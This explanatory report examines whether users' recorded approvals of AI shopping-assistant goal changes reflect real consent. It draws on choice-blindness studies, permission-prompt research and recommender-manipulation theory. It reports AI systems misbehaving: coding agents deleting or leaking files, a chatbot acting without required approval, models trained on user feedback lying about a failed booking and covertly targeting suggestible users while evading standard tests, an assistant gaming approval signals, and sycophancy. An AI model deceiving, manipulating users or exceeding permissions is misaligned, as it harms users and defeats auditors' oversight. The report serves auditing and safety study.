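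Sometimes users let agents act without asking them at all. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, for example by deleting or leaking them. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these incidents. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt didn't make clear what the agent was about to do. For example, a user who approves a short command to run a setup script also approves whatever that script contains.

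These figures can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because people seldom report the occasions when nothing went wrong. They do suggest that a log should record a user's choice to switch off the prompts as one decision. Recording it as hundreds of separate approvals would make the user seem far more attentive than they were.

### How far permission prompts resemble goal confirmations

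A permission prompt and a goal confirmation both interrupt people in the middle of a task and ask them to agree to wording the system chose. The habits one creates could plausibly affect the other, but it is harder to apply figures from one to the other.

A coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times in a session, often for commands the user can barely interpret. A shopping assistant might ask about the goal three or four times, in plain English, and the user knows the answer better than anyone else. A command can also be dangerous regardless of what the user wants, whereas an e-bike is a mistake only if the user doesn't want one. For these reasons, the 13.6% refusal rate in Anthropic's test is a poor guide to how many shoppers would approve a goal they didn't have.

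Yan's experiment is closer, because the prompts were in everyday language and two of the overreaching actions were unrequested purchases. Among people asked to approve every action, about a third said yes to the insurance and about a third to the lounge pass. In the group that wrote rules, 61% of those who saw each prompt said yes. But these were small sums of imaginary money, and people would presumably think harder about £1,400 of their own.

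Users might not think harder about the goal, though. When the assistant asks whether the user is now looking for an e-bike, the user loses nothing by saying yes and can still back out later. Rubber-stamping therefore explains how the £300 limit disappeared better than it explains why the user paid £1,400. By the time the payment page appeared, the assistant had removed the used bicycles from the results, so even a user who read the page carefully would have had nothing to compare the e-bike with.

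### Remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy is to ask less often, which saves users some effort but saved little time in Yan's experiment. People who wrote rules saw 40% fewer prompts than people who approved everything, but including the time they spent on the rules, they finished only about 13 seconds sooner, which could easily be chance. They also didn't scrutinise the remaining prompts any better. For an auditor, fewer prompts mean fewer log entries and longer gaps in which the goal can change without a record.

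Each of several ways to reduce the number of prompts creates its own problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 21 AI agent systems in commercial or public use. It points out that an "always allow" button silently widens what an agent may do, and that the systems have no principled way to narrow it again. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* argues that an assistant that predicts the user's answers can greatly reduce the number of decisions users face. However, an assistant that learned from rubber-stamped approvals would learn to approve.

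Logs can also be wrong when an agent predicts the user's approval instead of asking for it. In a test reported in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". It explained that it had inferred permission from the researchers' request. That was harmless, and arguably reasonable, but a log that listed the draft as approved would be wrong, so logs need a separate label for inferred permission.

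Anthropic's figures offer some support for asking users to confirm only large changes. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully because more depends on them. But plans may also need correcting more often, in which case the difference is weak evidence that users pay more attention to them.

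It is hard to decide what counts as a large change. If the assistant must ask only when it raises the price limit by 20% or more, it could go from £300 to over £1,400 in nine steps of 19% without asking once. To prevent this, the system should measure each change against the last goal that the user stated in their own words, rather than against the previous step. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and a student and a surgeon will have different ideas about what a large increase is.

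Asking users to restate the goal in their own words makes rubber-stamping much harder, because there is no button to press. Someone who has forgotten the £300 limit may remember it while typing. But typing takes time and effort. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) had people search several thousand real events in New York, with a chance of winning tickets to the one they chose. Chat users spent an estimated 36.8% of the session writing queries and waiting for replies, compared with 2.6% for those using menus and a search box. Chat users were also more likely to choose one of the first ten events displayed (62.8% against 49.0%).

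Allu and Kagan call this prompting fatigue, and suggest that the effort of writing leaves people with less patience to examine the results. They acknowledge that some people may instead have stopped early because the rest of the list was no better. If they are right about fatigue, requiring restatements could make users less careful about the choice that follows. Repetition makes the problem worse, and one of the 12 heavy chatbot users surveyed in *RecalibrateGPT* (2026) complained, "I kept retyping the same constraints because the answer drifted".

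Restatements can also leave out conditions that still apply, such as the £300 limit. People tend to describe what they think is available. One of Allu and Kagan's chat users asked for food events, which the catalogue didn't contain, and a shopper who has seen hardly any decent used bicycles may not think to ask for one.

A version that takes less effort would ask only about the condition that is about to change. Before showing e-bikes at £1,400, the assistant could display the old limit and ask, "You said under £300. What's the most you'd spend now?", with an empty box and no suggested figure. Typing four digits takes a couple of seconds, and few users would enter "1400" without noticing that it is above their old limit. The answer would be good evidence that the user had accepted the higher price, but not that the assistant had acted fairly.

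## Approving a goal that someone else worded

Even a rested, careful user may read the assistant's question, think about it for ten seconds and approve a goal they hadn't wanted until the assistant put it into words. The closest psychological research deals with a more extreme case, in which people accept a false record of a choice they made seconds earlier.

### Choice blindness

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has swapped the option you chose for one you rejected. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) describes the original demonstration. An experimenter showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and handed them the chosen photograph so they could explain their choice. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and explained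 why they preferred a face they had just rejected. The effect also appeared when people chose between jams and teas in a supermarket.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with text on a screen. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI-written answers, a kind of judgement that AI companies collect to train their models. After half of the choices, the workers saw a new page with the selected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked for a reason. For four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the rejected answer instead.

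The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of theirs. Their reasons for the swapped answers were as long as their reasons for real choices and took as long to write. One worker had chosen an answer explaining that people call Lucifer the morning star because Venus shines brightly at dawn. The page then showed a different answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised its "specific and accurate information".

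The content of the reasons was more useful than their length. Of the 182 reasons workers gave without objecting, 42 fitted the answer on the page, 69 fitted the answer they had actually chosen, and 71 were too vague to trace to either, such as "Good response. I like it". AI models classified the reasons and Wu checked them, so the exact split is uncertain. Still, an auditor who has users' reasons should compare them with the products. For example, someone who approves an e-bike because it will be cheap and easy to repair may still be thinking of the used bicycle.

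### How strongly silence supports a record

If everyone accepts a true record of their choice, then a failure to object in Wu's experiment has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.91, or about 1.1, in favor of the record being right. An auditor who thought the record had a 50% chance of being right would raise that to about 52%.

In practice, a few people reject true records. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with faces in which 0.4% to 3.9% of responses to true records were false alarms, depending on the group. Rates like these would reduce Wu's ratio to between 1.06 and 1.09. An objection would be much better evidence, with a ratio between 2 and 22 in favour of the record being wrong.

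The result was very different for RoomLine, a telephone booking system, where a yes had a ratio of about 94. RoomLine's callers could compare the system's guess with the time or day they needed, and a wrong guess could spoil the booking. Wu's workers had no further use for either answer and couldn't see the one they had chosen. RoomLine's prompt also presented the guess as a question, while Wu's page presented the choice as a fact and requested reasons for it.

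A shopper falls somewhere between the two. The bicycle user could easily check "under £300" against what they had typed, but they had no earlier view about paying in instalments to compare with the assistant's wording.

RoomLine's callers had also learned to expect mistakes. Marchant and colleagues tested whether such expectations matter by staging a computer fault halfway through one of their experiments. An actor playing a researcher then either fixed it confidently or admitted lacking the skills. Participants could report a swap by clicking an "I chose the other card" button. At the next swap, 44% of those who had met the incompetent researcher clicked it, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no fault. The groups were small, and the difference had faded by the last swap. But if shoppers behave similarly, their approvals will be weaker evidence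 the more they trust the assistant.

### Noticing and saying nothing

Some people who appear blind to a swap have noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, asked 41 people to choose between colour photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps at once. The researchers then revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet that showed every pair. Across both kinds of report, participants identified 92.1% of the swaps. They seldom picked pairs that hadn't been swapped, so they weren't simply guessing. Their pupils also widened more at swapped photographs than at unswapped ones, even when they said nothing, which suggests surprise.

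Most participants who had reported only some of the swaps said they had blamed a wrong key press or a computer error for the others. Nine of the ten who had reported none said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight of the ten had made up reasons for photographs they hadn't chosen. In a second experiment with 23 people and black-and-white faces, participants reported 59.8% of swaps at once and 71.7% in total, so they probably failed to notice swaps more often when the pictures were harder to tell apart.

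The table shows how strongly a failure to object supports the record in each experiment. The entries for Wu and for Grassi and colleagues are based on the assumption that nobody objected to a true record.

| Experiment | Objected to a false record | Objected to a true record | Ratio for not objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, AI-written answers | 9% | 0% (assumed) | about 1.1 |
| Marchant and colleagues, faces, no staged fault | 18% | 3.1% | about 1.2 |
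| Marchant and colleagues, first swap after meeting the incompetent researcher | 44% | 2.2% | about 1.7 |
| Grassi and colleagues, colour photographs | 56.4% | 0% (assumed) | about 2.3 |
| Grassi and colleagues, faces | 59.8% | 0% (assumed) | about 2.5 |

Even the highest of these is weak evidence. A confirmation log doesn't show whether a user missed an error or noticed it and let it pass, and these users need different help. A shopper who sees "You're looking for an e-bike" and assumes they tapped the wrong thing might use a button labelled "That's not what I asked for", but one who hasn't noticed the error needs to see their original request. Participants in Marchant and colleagues' experiment had such a button, and most didn't use it.

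Grassi and colleagues also found that people reported more swaps when they had been confident in their choices. A shopper with a firm limit of £300 is therefore more likely to object to a false summary than one with a vague wish for "something to get to work on". When the goal is vaguer, the assistant has more room to influence it, and the user's silence is weaker evidence that the summary was accurate.

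### Whether a false record changes the next choice

A false record would be a bigger problem if accepting it changed what people wanted. Johansson and colleagues tested this with 40 people, mostly students, who chose between faces in 15 pairs. The experimenter swapped three of each person's choices. Participants then chose again from all the pairs, this time with no swaps.

| First-round record | Chose the same face as they originally had |
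|---|---|
| True | 93.3% |
| False, all swaps | 56.6% |
| False, participant noticed | 82.5% |
| False, participant did not notice | 43.8% |

After an unnoticed swap, participants chose the face they had originally rejected more often than the one they had preferred. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because people with weak preferences were probably less likely to notice a swap and more likely to change their minds. Counting all swaps, noticed or not, avoids this problem because the swaps were random. Participants still chose the face they had originally preferred 37 percentage points less often after a swap than after a true record.

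In a second experiment, Johansson and colleagues tested whether participants came to like the rejected face just because they had looked at it longer. They had some people look at the rejected photograph for ten seconds, without pretending that these people had chosen it. This group later repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% for people misled by a swap. Looking longer may explain part of the change, but believing that they had chosen the face seems to have mattered more. Johansson and colleagues suggest that people work out what they like partly from what they think they chose.

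A false record can influence a person's later choice, so a later confirmation is weaker evidence that an earlier one was right. In the first experiment, the second choice agreed with a true record 93.3% of the time and with a false record 43.4% of the time, so agreement was only about 2.1 times as likely when the record was true. If false records had no effect on people, the second choice would have agreed with a false record only about 6.7% of the time, and agreement would have been about 14 times as likely when the record was true.

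Suppose the assistant writes "Since you're interested in e-bikes, here are some good ones" to a user who has only glanced at one, and the user doesn't object. Seven minutes later, the assistant asks whether the user wants an e-bike, and the user sincerely says yes. The user does want one by then, but the assistant's earlier remark may have helped create that interest. An auditor should therefore look for the first time the assistant attributed the new goal to the user, which may be well before the first recorded approval. Catch questions can influence users in the same way, so a system that uses them should correct the wording immediately.

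### An experiment that found no effect

Psychologists have long believed that choosing something makes people like it more, but the standard experiment had a serious flaw. Participants rated some items, chose between two that they had rated similarly, and then rated them again. The chosen item's rating usually rose and the rejected one's fell. Johansson and colleagues describe how Chen and Risen got the same pattern when participants chose after both ratings, so the choice couldn't have affected either. A single rating measures liking imprecisely, and the item a person later chooses is probably the one they liked more all along. Some of the research that Kanwal and Tran cite on people valuing what they have chosen may have this flaw. The face experiment avoids it because the experimenter swapped choices at random.

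Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, objected instead that participants in experiments on faces or imaginary holidays judge poorly defined options with nothing at stake, and are often deceived. They designed an experiment with real money and no deception, and registered their hypothesis and analysis in advance.

In the first stage, each participant chose between a target lottery and an obviously better or worse one. One target had a 32% chance of paying £4.70 and otherwise paid £1.50. For some participants, the alternative had the same prizes but a 27% chance of the larger one, so they would choose the target. For others, the chance was 37%, so they would reject it. In the second stage, everyone chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse, such as one with a 38% chance of paying £3.70 and £1.70 otherwise. If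 merely choosing something makes people like it more, participants who had chosen the target in the first stage should have chosen it more often in the second than those who had rejected it.

Having chosen the targets earlier made almost no difference to how often participants picked them later. Among the 586 participants who always picked the obviously better lottery in the first stage, those who had chosen the targets picked them in an average of 6.05 of the eight second-stage decisions, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a fairly small effect.

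Both this result and the face experiment could be right. Participants in the lottery experiment knew why they had made their first choice and could learn nothing about their tastes from it. Someone who thinks they preferred a particular face has more reason to conclude that they like it. A shopper who accepts "You're interested in e-bikes" is in a similar position, because the appeal of an e-bike is partly a matter of taste. A price limit is more like a lottery, because its meaning is clear and money is at stake. An auditor should therefore take seriously that a false summary may have created a liking for e-bikes, but should want more evidence before concluding that it also persuaded the user to spend £1,400.

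### Displayed ratings and suggested text

Recommenders can influence people's reports of what they like without misrepresenting an earlier choice. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) ran laboratory experiments in which people rated television programmes immediately after watching them. Their ratings shifted towards the rating the recommender displayed, an effect called anchoring. The shift was roughly proportional to how far the researchers moved the displayed rating. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was.

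The viewers had just watched the programme, so they could have ignored the system's rating. A shopper who has never ridden an e-bike has less experience to rely on and may be easier to influence. A message such as "This e-bike is a 92% match for you" could affect their answer to "Is this what you're looking for?" However, the experiments measured ratings, and someone can rate a product highly without wanting to buy it.

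*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* warns that anchored ratings also distort the system's record of what users like and reduce the quality of later recommendations. It explores a way to adjust the ratings afterwards. An auditor could do something similar with a confirmation log only if the log included what the user saw.

A simpler precaution is to ask users before showing them the system's guess. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) finds that people predict their own ratings better than recommenders do, so asking first could improve the recommendations as well as the log.

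Users may change their first answer after seeing the system's answer. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) reports an experiment in which people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed it on 32.7% of the trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs and 0.3% of those where it matched. Deferring to the AI may be sensible on a perceptual task like this, and shoppers know their own wishes better than they can judge a crowd of faces. Even so, a log should keep the user's first answer when the assistant responds with a different suggestion.

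Suggested text can influence opinions too. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had people write with an AI assistant that favoured one side of an issue. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their writing and in a later survey. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), the study had more than 1,500 participants, and those with the biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. Most didn't notice the bias.

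Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found a similar effect in two experiments with 2,582 participants in total (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, 2024). The suggestions shifted people's views more than reading prepared arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers think this is because users of the assistant in effect write the biased view themselves. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift.

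These experiments concerned social issues and measured opinions soon after the writing, so they don't show that an assistant can make someone want an e-bike, or how long that desire would last. But they weaken the assumption that a typed restatement always expresses the user's own view. If the user types "I want something" and accepts the assistant's suggested ending, "electric with low monthly payments", the finished sentence looks like the user's own wording, and writing it may make the user more inclined to agree with it.

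### Paraphrases, suggested questions and one-tap replies

When an assistant paraphrases the user's goal, the auditor should check whether it asked the user to confirm the paraphrase or assumed it was right. "Do you want an e-bike now, or are you still looking for a used bicycle?" gives the user a chance to correct the assistant. If the assistant instead asks "Since you want an e-bike, which colour would you like?", a user who answers "Blue" hasn't clearly approved the e-bike, so the log should record the answer as a choice of colour. The assistant should also ask for the user's own description before offering a paraphrase, and keep both. If the user writes "something that gets me up the hill" and the assistant turns this into "an e-bike", the auditor can then see that the user described a problem and the assistant chose the solution.

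Suggested follow-up questions can make the assistant's ideas look like the user's. Suppose the assistant displays three buttons: "Which e-bike is best for hills?", "Can I pay monthly?" and "What's the lightest e-bike?" The user taps the second, and the transcript then contains a user message about monthly payments. An auditor checking who first mentioned them might attribute the idea to the user, so the log needs to record who proposed the wording.

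The choice among the buttons is also weak evidence of what the user wants. If all three lead towards an e-bike, any tap will appear to show an interest in e-bikes, but which button the user taps is no evidence of whether they want one at all. The auditor can learn a little more from whether the user tapped a button or ignored all three, but people also tap suggestions out of curiosity or because typing on a phone is tedious. A button labelled "Show me more used bicycles" would make the choice more informative, if some good used bicycles were available.

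One-tap replies cause the most trouble when they include reasons. Suppose the buttons are labelled "Yes, monthly payments suit my budget" and "No thanks". The log then records a reason for a user who would have typed only "Yes", so it appears to contain what an auditor needs to establish a goal revision. The user may even come to believe the reason. People in Wu's experiment readily explained choices they hadn't made, and people in the writing experiments moved towards views the assistant had suggested.

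A one-tap reply should contain only the answer, such as "Yes" or "No". If the reason matters, the assistant can ask for it separately with an empty text box. Many users will leave the box blank, and the log should record that blank rather than a likely reason.

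## How a system optimised for engagement could produce approvals

Suggested replies, favourable paraphrases and well-timed questions add approvals to a log. A designer could choose them for that purpose, but a system trained to maximise engagement could also arrive at them by trial and error, without anyone at the company wanting to mislead users.

### Why no one need intend it

Developers who train a system on purchases or viewing time don't specify how it should get them. The training process varies what the system shows and says, scores the results, and makes the higher-scoring behaviour more common. If sessions that open with e-bikes score higher, the system will open with e-bikes more often. The score is the same whether the buyer arrived wanting an e-bike or started wanting one during the session.

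Some recommenders use reinforcement learning, which trains them to maximise total reward over many steps. The reward at each step is usually the user's engagement at that step, so it depends on the user's state of mind at the time. Carroll and colleagues use the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories to show how this can reward a recommender for influencing the user.

Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him one or do nothing, and doing nothing earns 0. The first conspiracy theory earns −100, but it also turns Bob into someone who likes them, so each later one earns 100. Over H steps, a system that always shows them earns

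−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

Influencing Bob lowers the total reward over one step, leaves it unchanged over two and raises it over any longer period. The number of steps over which the system adds up its reward is called its horizon. For any horizon longer than two steps, the policy that maximises engagement always influences Bob. The total includes his original objection, but his later enjoyment outweighs it.

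The two-step threshold depends on the numbers in the example. If showing the first conspiracy theory reduced the reward by 1,000, influencing Bob would be the better policy only over more than 11 steps. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with two states of mind, where the user cannot return to the first after changing. If the average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, influence becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough. A real Bob could delete the app after the first video, which would make influence much less rewarding for the system.

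Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. It rules out influence that takes many steps, but it also leaves out harms that appear later. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust over the following weeks, so a system that optimises only for the next step will choose it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A shopping assistant with a short horizon might oversell today, but if its horizon were lengthened, it might spend a month getting the user interested in e-bikes.

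### What approvals add

Suppose that after each step the system asks Bob, "Would you like more of these?", and that each yes adds 60 to its reward. Bob would originally have said no, but the system asks him after the video, when he already likes conspiracy theories, so he says yes. Always influencing him now earns 100(H − 2) + 60H, which is 120 over two steps instead of 0. If a yes added more than 100, influencing him would produce a net gain within a single step, so even a system that never looked ahead would do it.

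Whether the bonus makes a difference depends on which approvals count. If the system could earn the same 60 by asking the original Bob to confirm that he wants no conspiracy theories, it would collect the bonus under either policy, so the bonus would not affect which policy it chose. A shop is unlikely to reward all approvals equally, because approval of a £1,400 e-bike is worth more to it than approval of a £280 bicycle.

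An approval can also have value that the reward doesn't count, if it protects the operator in an audit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a shop earns £8 per session from an honest assistant and £20 from one that steers users towards e-bikes. An auditor treats large unexplained changes of goal as suspect, and the resulting refunds and fines cost the shop an average of £15 per steered session. The shop then nets £5 from a steered session, £3 less than from an honest one.

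Now the auditor decides that a recorded yes explains the change. If 85% of steered users say yes, the expected cost falls to 0.15 × £15 = £2.25 and steering nets £17.75, so the auditor's rule has made steering the more profitable choice. Nobody at the shop has to plan this either, because managers who try two versions of the assistant and keep the one with the higher profit after complaints will pick the one that steers and then asks.

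### Where the extra approvals come from

The simplest way for a system to get more approvals is to wait to ask until exposure has made the user more likely to agree. Most users would refuse if asked about e-bikes at the start of the session, so a system that earns more from a yes will tend to ask later. In the good log entry for the bicycle session, the assistant first showed e-bikes at 18:22 and first asked about them at 18:33. That eleven-minute gap is long enough to merit an auditor's attention, although an assistant might also wait because it has nothing to ask about until the user shows some interest.

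A recommender can get approval for a large change by splitting it into small ones, even from users who would refuse the whole change at once. Suppose only 10% of users would agree to go from spending £300 to buying a £1,400 e-bike on credit, but each of six smaller steps has a 90% chance of a yes. About 53% of users (0.9⁶) would then accept all six. The approval rate in the log would be 90% instead of 10%, and no single question would look unreasonable.

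A system can also predict how likely each user is to say yes and ask only when the chance is high. It might wait until someone has just praised an e-bike, or until late in a session, when consent fatigue has set in. Operators could fairly describe this as courtesy, since it spares users irrelevant questions. But it also skews the log towards approvals, because the system never asks the users most likely to refuse.

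Wording is easy to optimise because a company can show different versions to random users and keep the most successful one. "Shall I find something that makes the hill easier?" will probably get more approvals than "Shall I drop your £300 limit?", though both might lead to the same search. Wording the refusal as "No, I'll struggle up the hill" would also put some people off refusing.

Refusals may initially go unrecorded for an ordinary engineering reason. The assistant has to store a goal that the user has confirmed, but a rejected proposal changes nothing, so a programmer may see no reason to store it. If someone later builds the confirmation log from the assistant's memory, the log will show a 100% approval rate however many proposals users rejected.

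### The same thousand users, asked differently

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant for a used bicycle under £300. As in the earlier examples, they say yes to 94% of the wordings that fit what they want at that moment and to 6% of those that don't.

Under one policy, the assistant asks everybody about e-bikes before showing any. At that point 150 users want one, and 141 of them say yes, as do 51 of the other 850. Under another policy, the assistant fills the results with e-bikes for twenty minutes, after which 500 users want one. It then asks only those who have opened at least three. This group contains 450 users who want an e-bike, of whom 423 say yes, and 50 who don't, of whom 3 say yes. The table also shows what would happen if the assistant waited twenty minutes but asked everybody.

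| Asking policy | Users asked | Yeses | Approval rate | Yeses that fit what the user wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody, before any e-bikes | 1,000 | 192 | 19% | 73% |
| Everybody, after twenty minutes | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 94% |
| Likely approvers, after twenty minutes | 500 | 426 | 85% | 99% |

The users in each row are the same people and equally careful, yet the policy that waits and selects has the highest approval rate and the most accurate approvals. Its operator could truthfully report that 99% of its approvals matched what users wanted, and an auditor who ranked assistants by approval rate or accuracy would put this one first.

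Whether the late policy is dishonest depends on what the assistant showed and hid during those twenty minutes, which the approval rate doesn't measure. Some of the 350 people who came to want an e-bike may have had excellent reasons, and asking people about something they've never seen isn't obviously fairer.

### Experiments on persuasion and disclosure

Theory shows only that an incentive exists. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, run in January and February 2026, is good evidence that current systems can act on it. The experiment had five groups of about 400 readers each. Readers in four of the groups used a chat agent powered by one of five leading models, and the results were similar across models.

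| What readers used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each reader's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that the agent was actually promoting. Readers who noticed no bias score zero. The 9.5% for concealed persuasion is the average score across all readers in that group, not the share who suspected something. In that group, 14.6% noticed some bias, and they were usually right about which books the agent was promoting.

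The warning and labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An auditor who finds "Sponsored" beside every e-bike in a log therefore shouldn't assume that users discounted the assistant's praise. Concealment made the agent less persuasive, but readers still chose sponsored books much more often than they did with neutral descriptions.

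Much of the persuasion seems to have come from disparaging the alternatives. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the agent added warnings to its descriptions of the others or described them flatly. The agents chose these tactics themselves, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A log that kept only the assistant's praise of e-bikes would miss a remark that the £280 bicycle was "fine, if you don't mind the wear".

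The experiment also provides a rough test of whether people choose differently when asked again after disclosure. Readers could keep their book or take $1 instead, and about a third kept the book, with no clear difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by 1.2 percentage points in the search group.

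If about 35% of each group kept the book at first, and nobody switched from cash to the book, about 86% of keepers in the persuasion groups stuck with it, compared with 97% in the search group. Sticking with the choice would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favour of the reader not having faced persuasion, far below the 2 in the earlier invented example of a second yes. However, some readers in the persuasion groups had chosen books that the agent wasn't promoting, and the disclosure didn't reveal a better option. Showing a shopper three good bicycles at £280 might change more minds.

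In three of the groups, though, the researchers had told the agents to persuade. In the clothing experiment by Zac and Gal, ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini also raised spending without being told to raise the price, and they tended to favour established brands. This doesn't show that training on user approval would teach a system to manipulate.

### Manipulation learned from simulated feedback

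Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had a language model talk to simulated users, and the models playing those users gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, they trained the language model to produce more of what had earned a thumbs-up. They never told it to deceive anyone.

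In one setting, a user wanted to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. After that, the booking model no longer learned to lie, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

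The system couldn't earn a good rating with the user's original goal, so it moved the user to another one, which is very close to recommender drift. If the user then agreed to stay at home, a confirmation log would contain a sincere approval of the new plan.

In a therapy-like setting, only 2% of simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to identify these users from background information and encouraged them, while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. A shopping assistant that steered only the most suggestible 2% of its users would hardly affect the overall approval rate, and a random sample of 100 sessions would have a 13% chance of including none of those users.

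These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that some settings were unrealistic. They also started with a small model, although larger ones showed similar problems. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce manipulation when some users reward it, but it doesn't measure how many real shoppers would reward it.

### What deployed systems have done

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a live test with users of Meta's AI assistant. The assistant's training rewarded responses likely to receive a heart, which users can add to any message. The version with the largest reward for hearts received 28% more of them than the ordinary version but scored 16% lower on a separate measure of helpfulness.

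The new version also said goodbye more often. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its responses, compared with 0.72% of the ordinary version's, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still typing. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. No one at Meta wanted this result, but training led the model to create more of the moments when users readily give approval. A shopping assistant might similarly learn to ask about an e-bike when the user is likely to say yes.

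The new version also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on approval might therefore produce an assistant that rarely asks what the user wants, because users seldom respond to questions with a heart. Its confirmation log could then contain few questions.

OpenAI had a similar problem on a larger scale in April 2025, when it updated its model GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it liked it. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI had treated users' approval as evidence that the model served them well, and an auditor of a confirmation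 log could make the same mistake.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, that users had rated. Conversations in which Claude might have distorted users' beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was much lower where users had acted on Claude's advice and, often, regretted it, so people apparently approved of the influence until they noticed something wrong with it.

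Still, the finished assistant won't necessarily have learned to seek such approval. In the same study, a preference model, which scores responses during training, picked the best of up to 32 responses to prompts designed to invite harmful influence. The model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and its choices did not substantially change the rate of harmful influence. A broader reward can apparently remove most of the incentive for harmful influence found in raw ratings, though here it didn't create an incentive to avoid such influence.

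The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a deployed video recommender, claims that feedback from real users directly reflects their preferences and so reduces reward hacking. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. The claim is partly right, because a system trained directly on feedback can't exploit the errors of a model that predicts feedback. But Bob's later enjoyment of conspiracy theories is real, and direct feedback would reward the system for causing it.

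These deployed systems show that training on approval can change a product in ways its developers didn't want. None of them learned when to ask users to confirm a shopping goal or how to word the request, so applying this finding to confirmation logs is an inference.

### When a recorded click is not consent

In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime, its paid membership scheme, without their consent. Popular Science's *Amazon tricked millions into renewing Prime subscriptions, FTC lawsuit claims* describes one allegation, that the button to complete a purchase often didn't make clear that it would also start a subscription. Amazon presumably had a record of each click, but the FTC argued that many customers hadn't known what they were agreeing to.

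Unlike Meta's goodbyes, this was allegedly deliberate. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) cites a draft memorandum in which Amazon's designers and researchers described techniques "designed to mislead or trick users". It also alleges that executives slowed or reversed clearer designs because they would reduce revenue. An internal memo reportedly warned that clarifying the process would cause a "shock" to business performance. Even if a misleading screen first arises by accident during testing, replacing it with an honest one will then look like a loss.

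US law allows subscriptions to renew automatically only if the company discloses the terms, obtains informed consent and provides a simple way to cancel, as JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* (2025) explains. Days before the trial, a judge ruled that Amazon had broken this law by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing the terms, according to MLex's *FTC scores key summary judgment win against Amazon* (2025). That ruling depended on the order of events, which a log of every screen would show but a record of clicks alone wouldn't.

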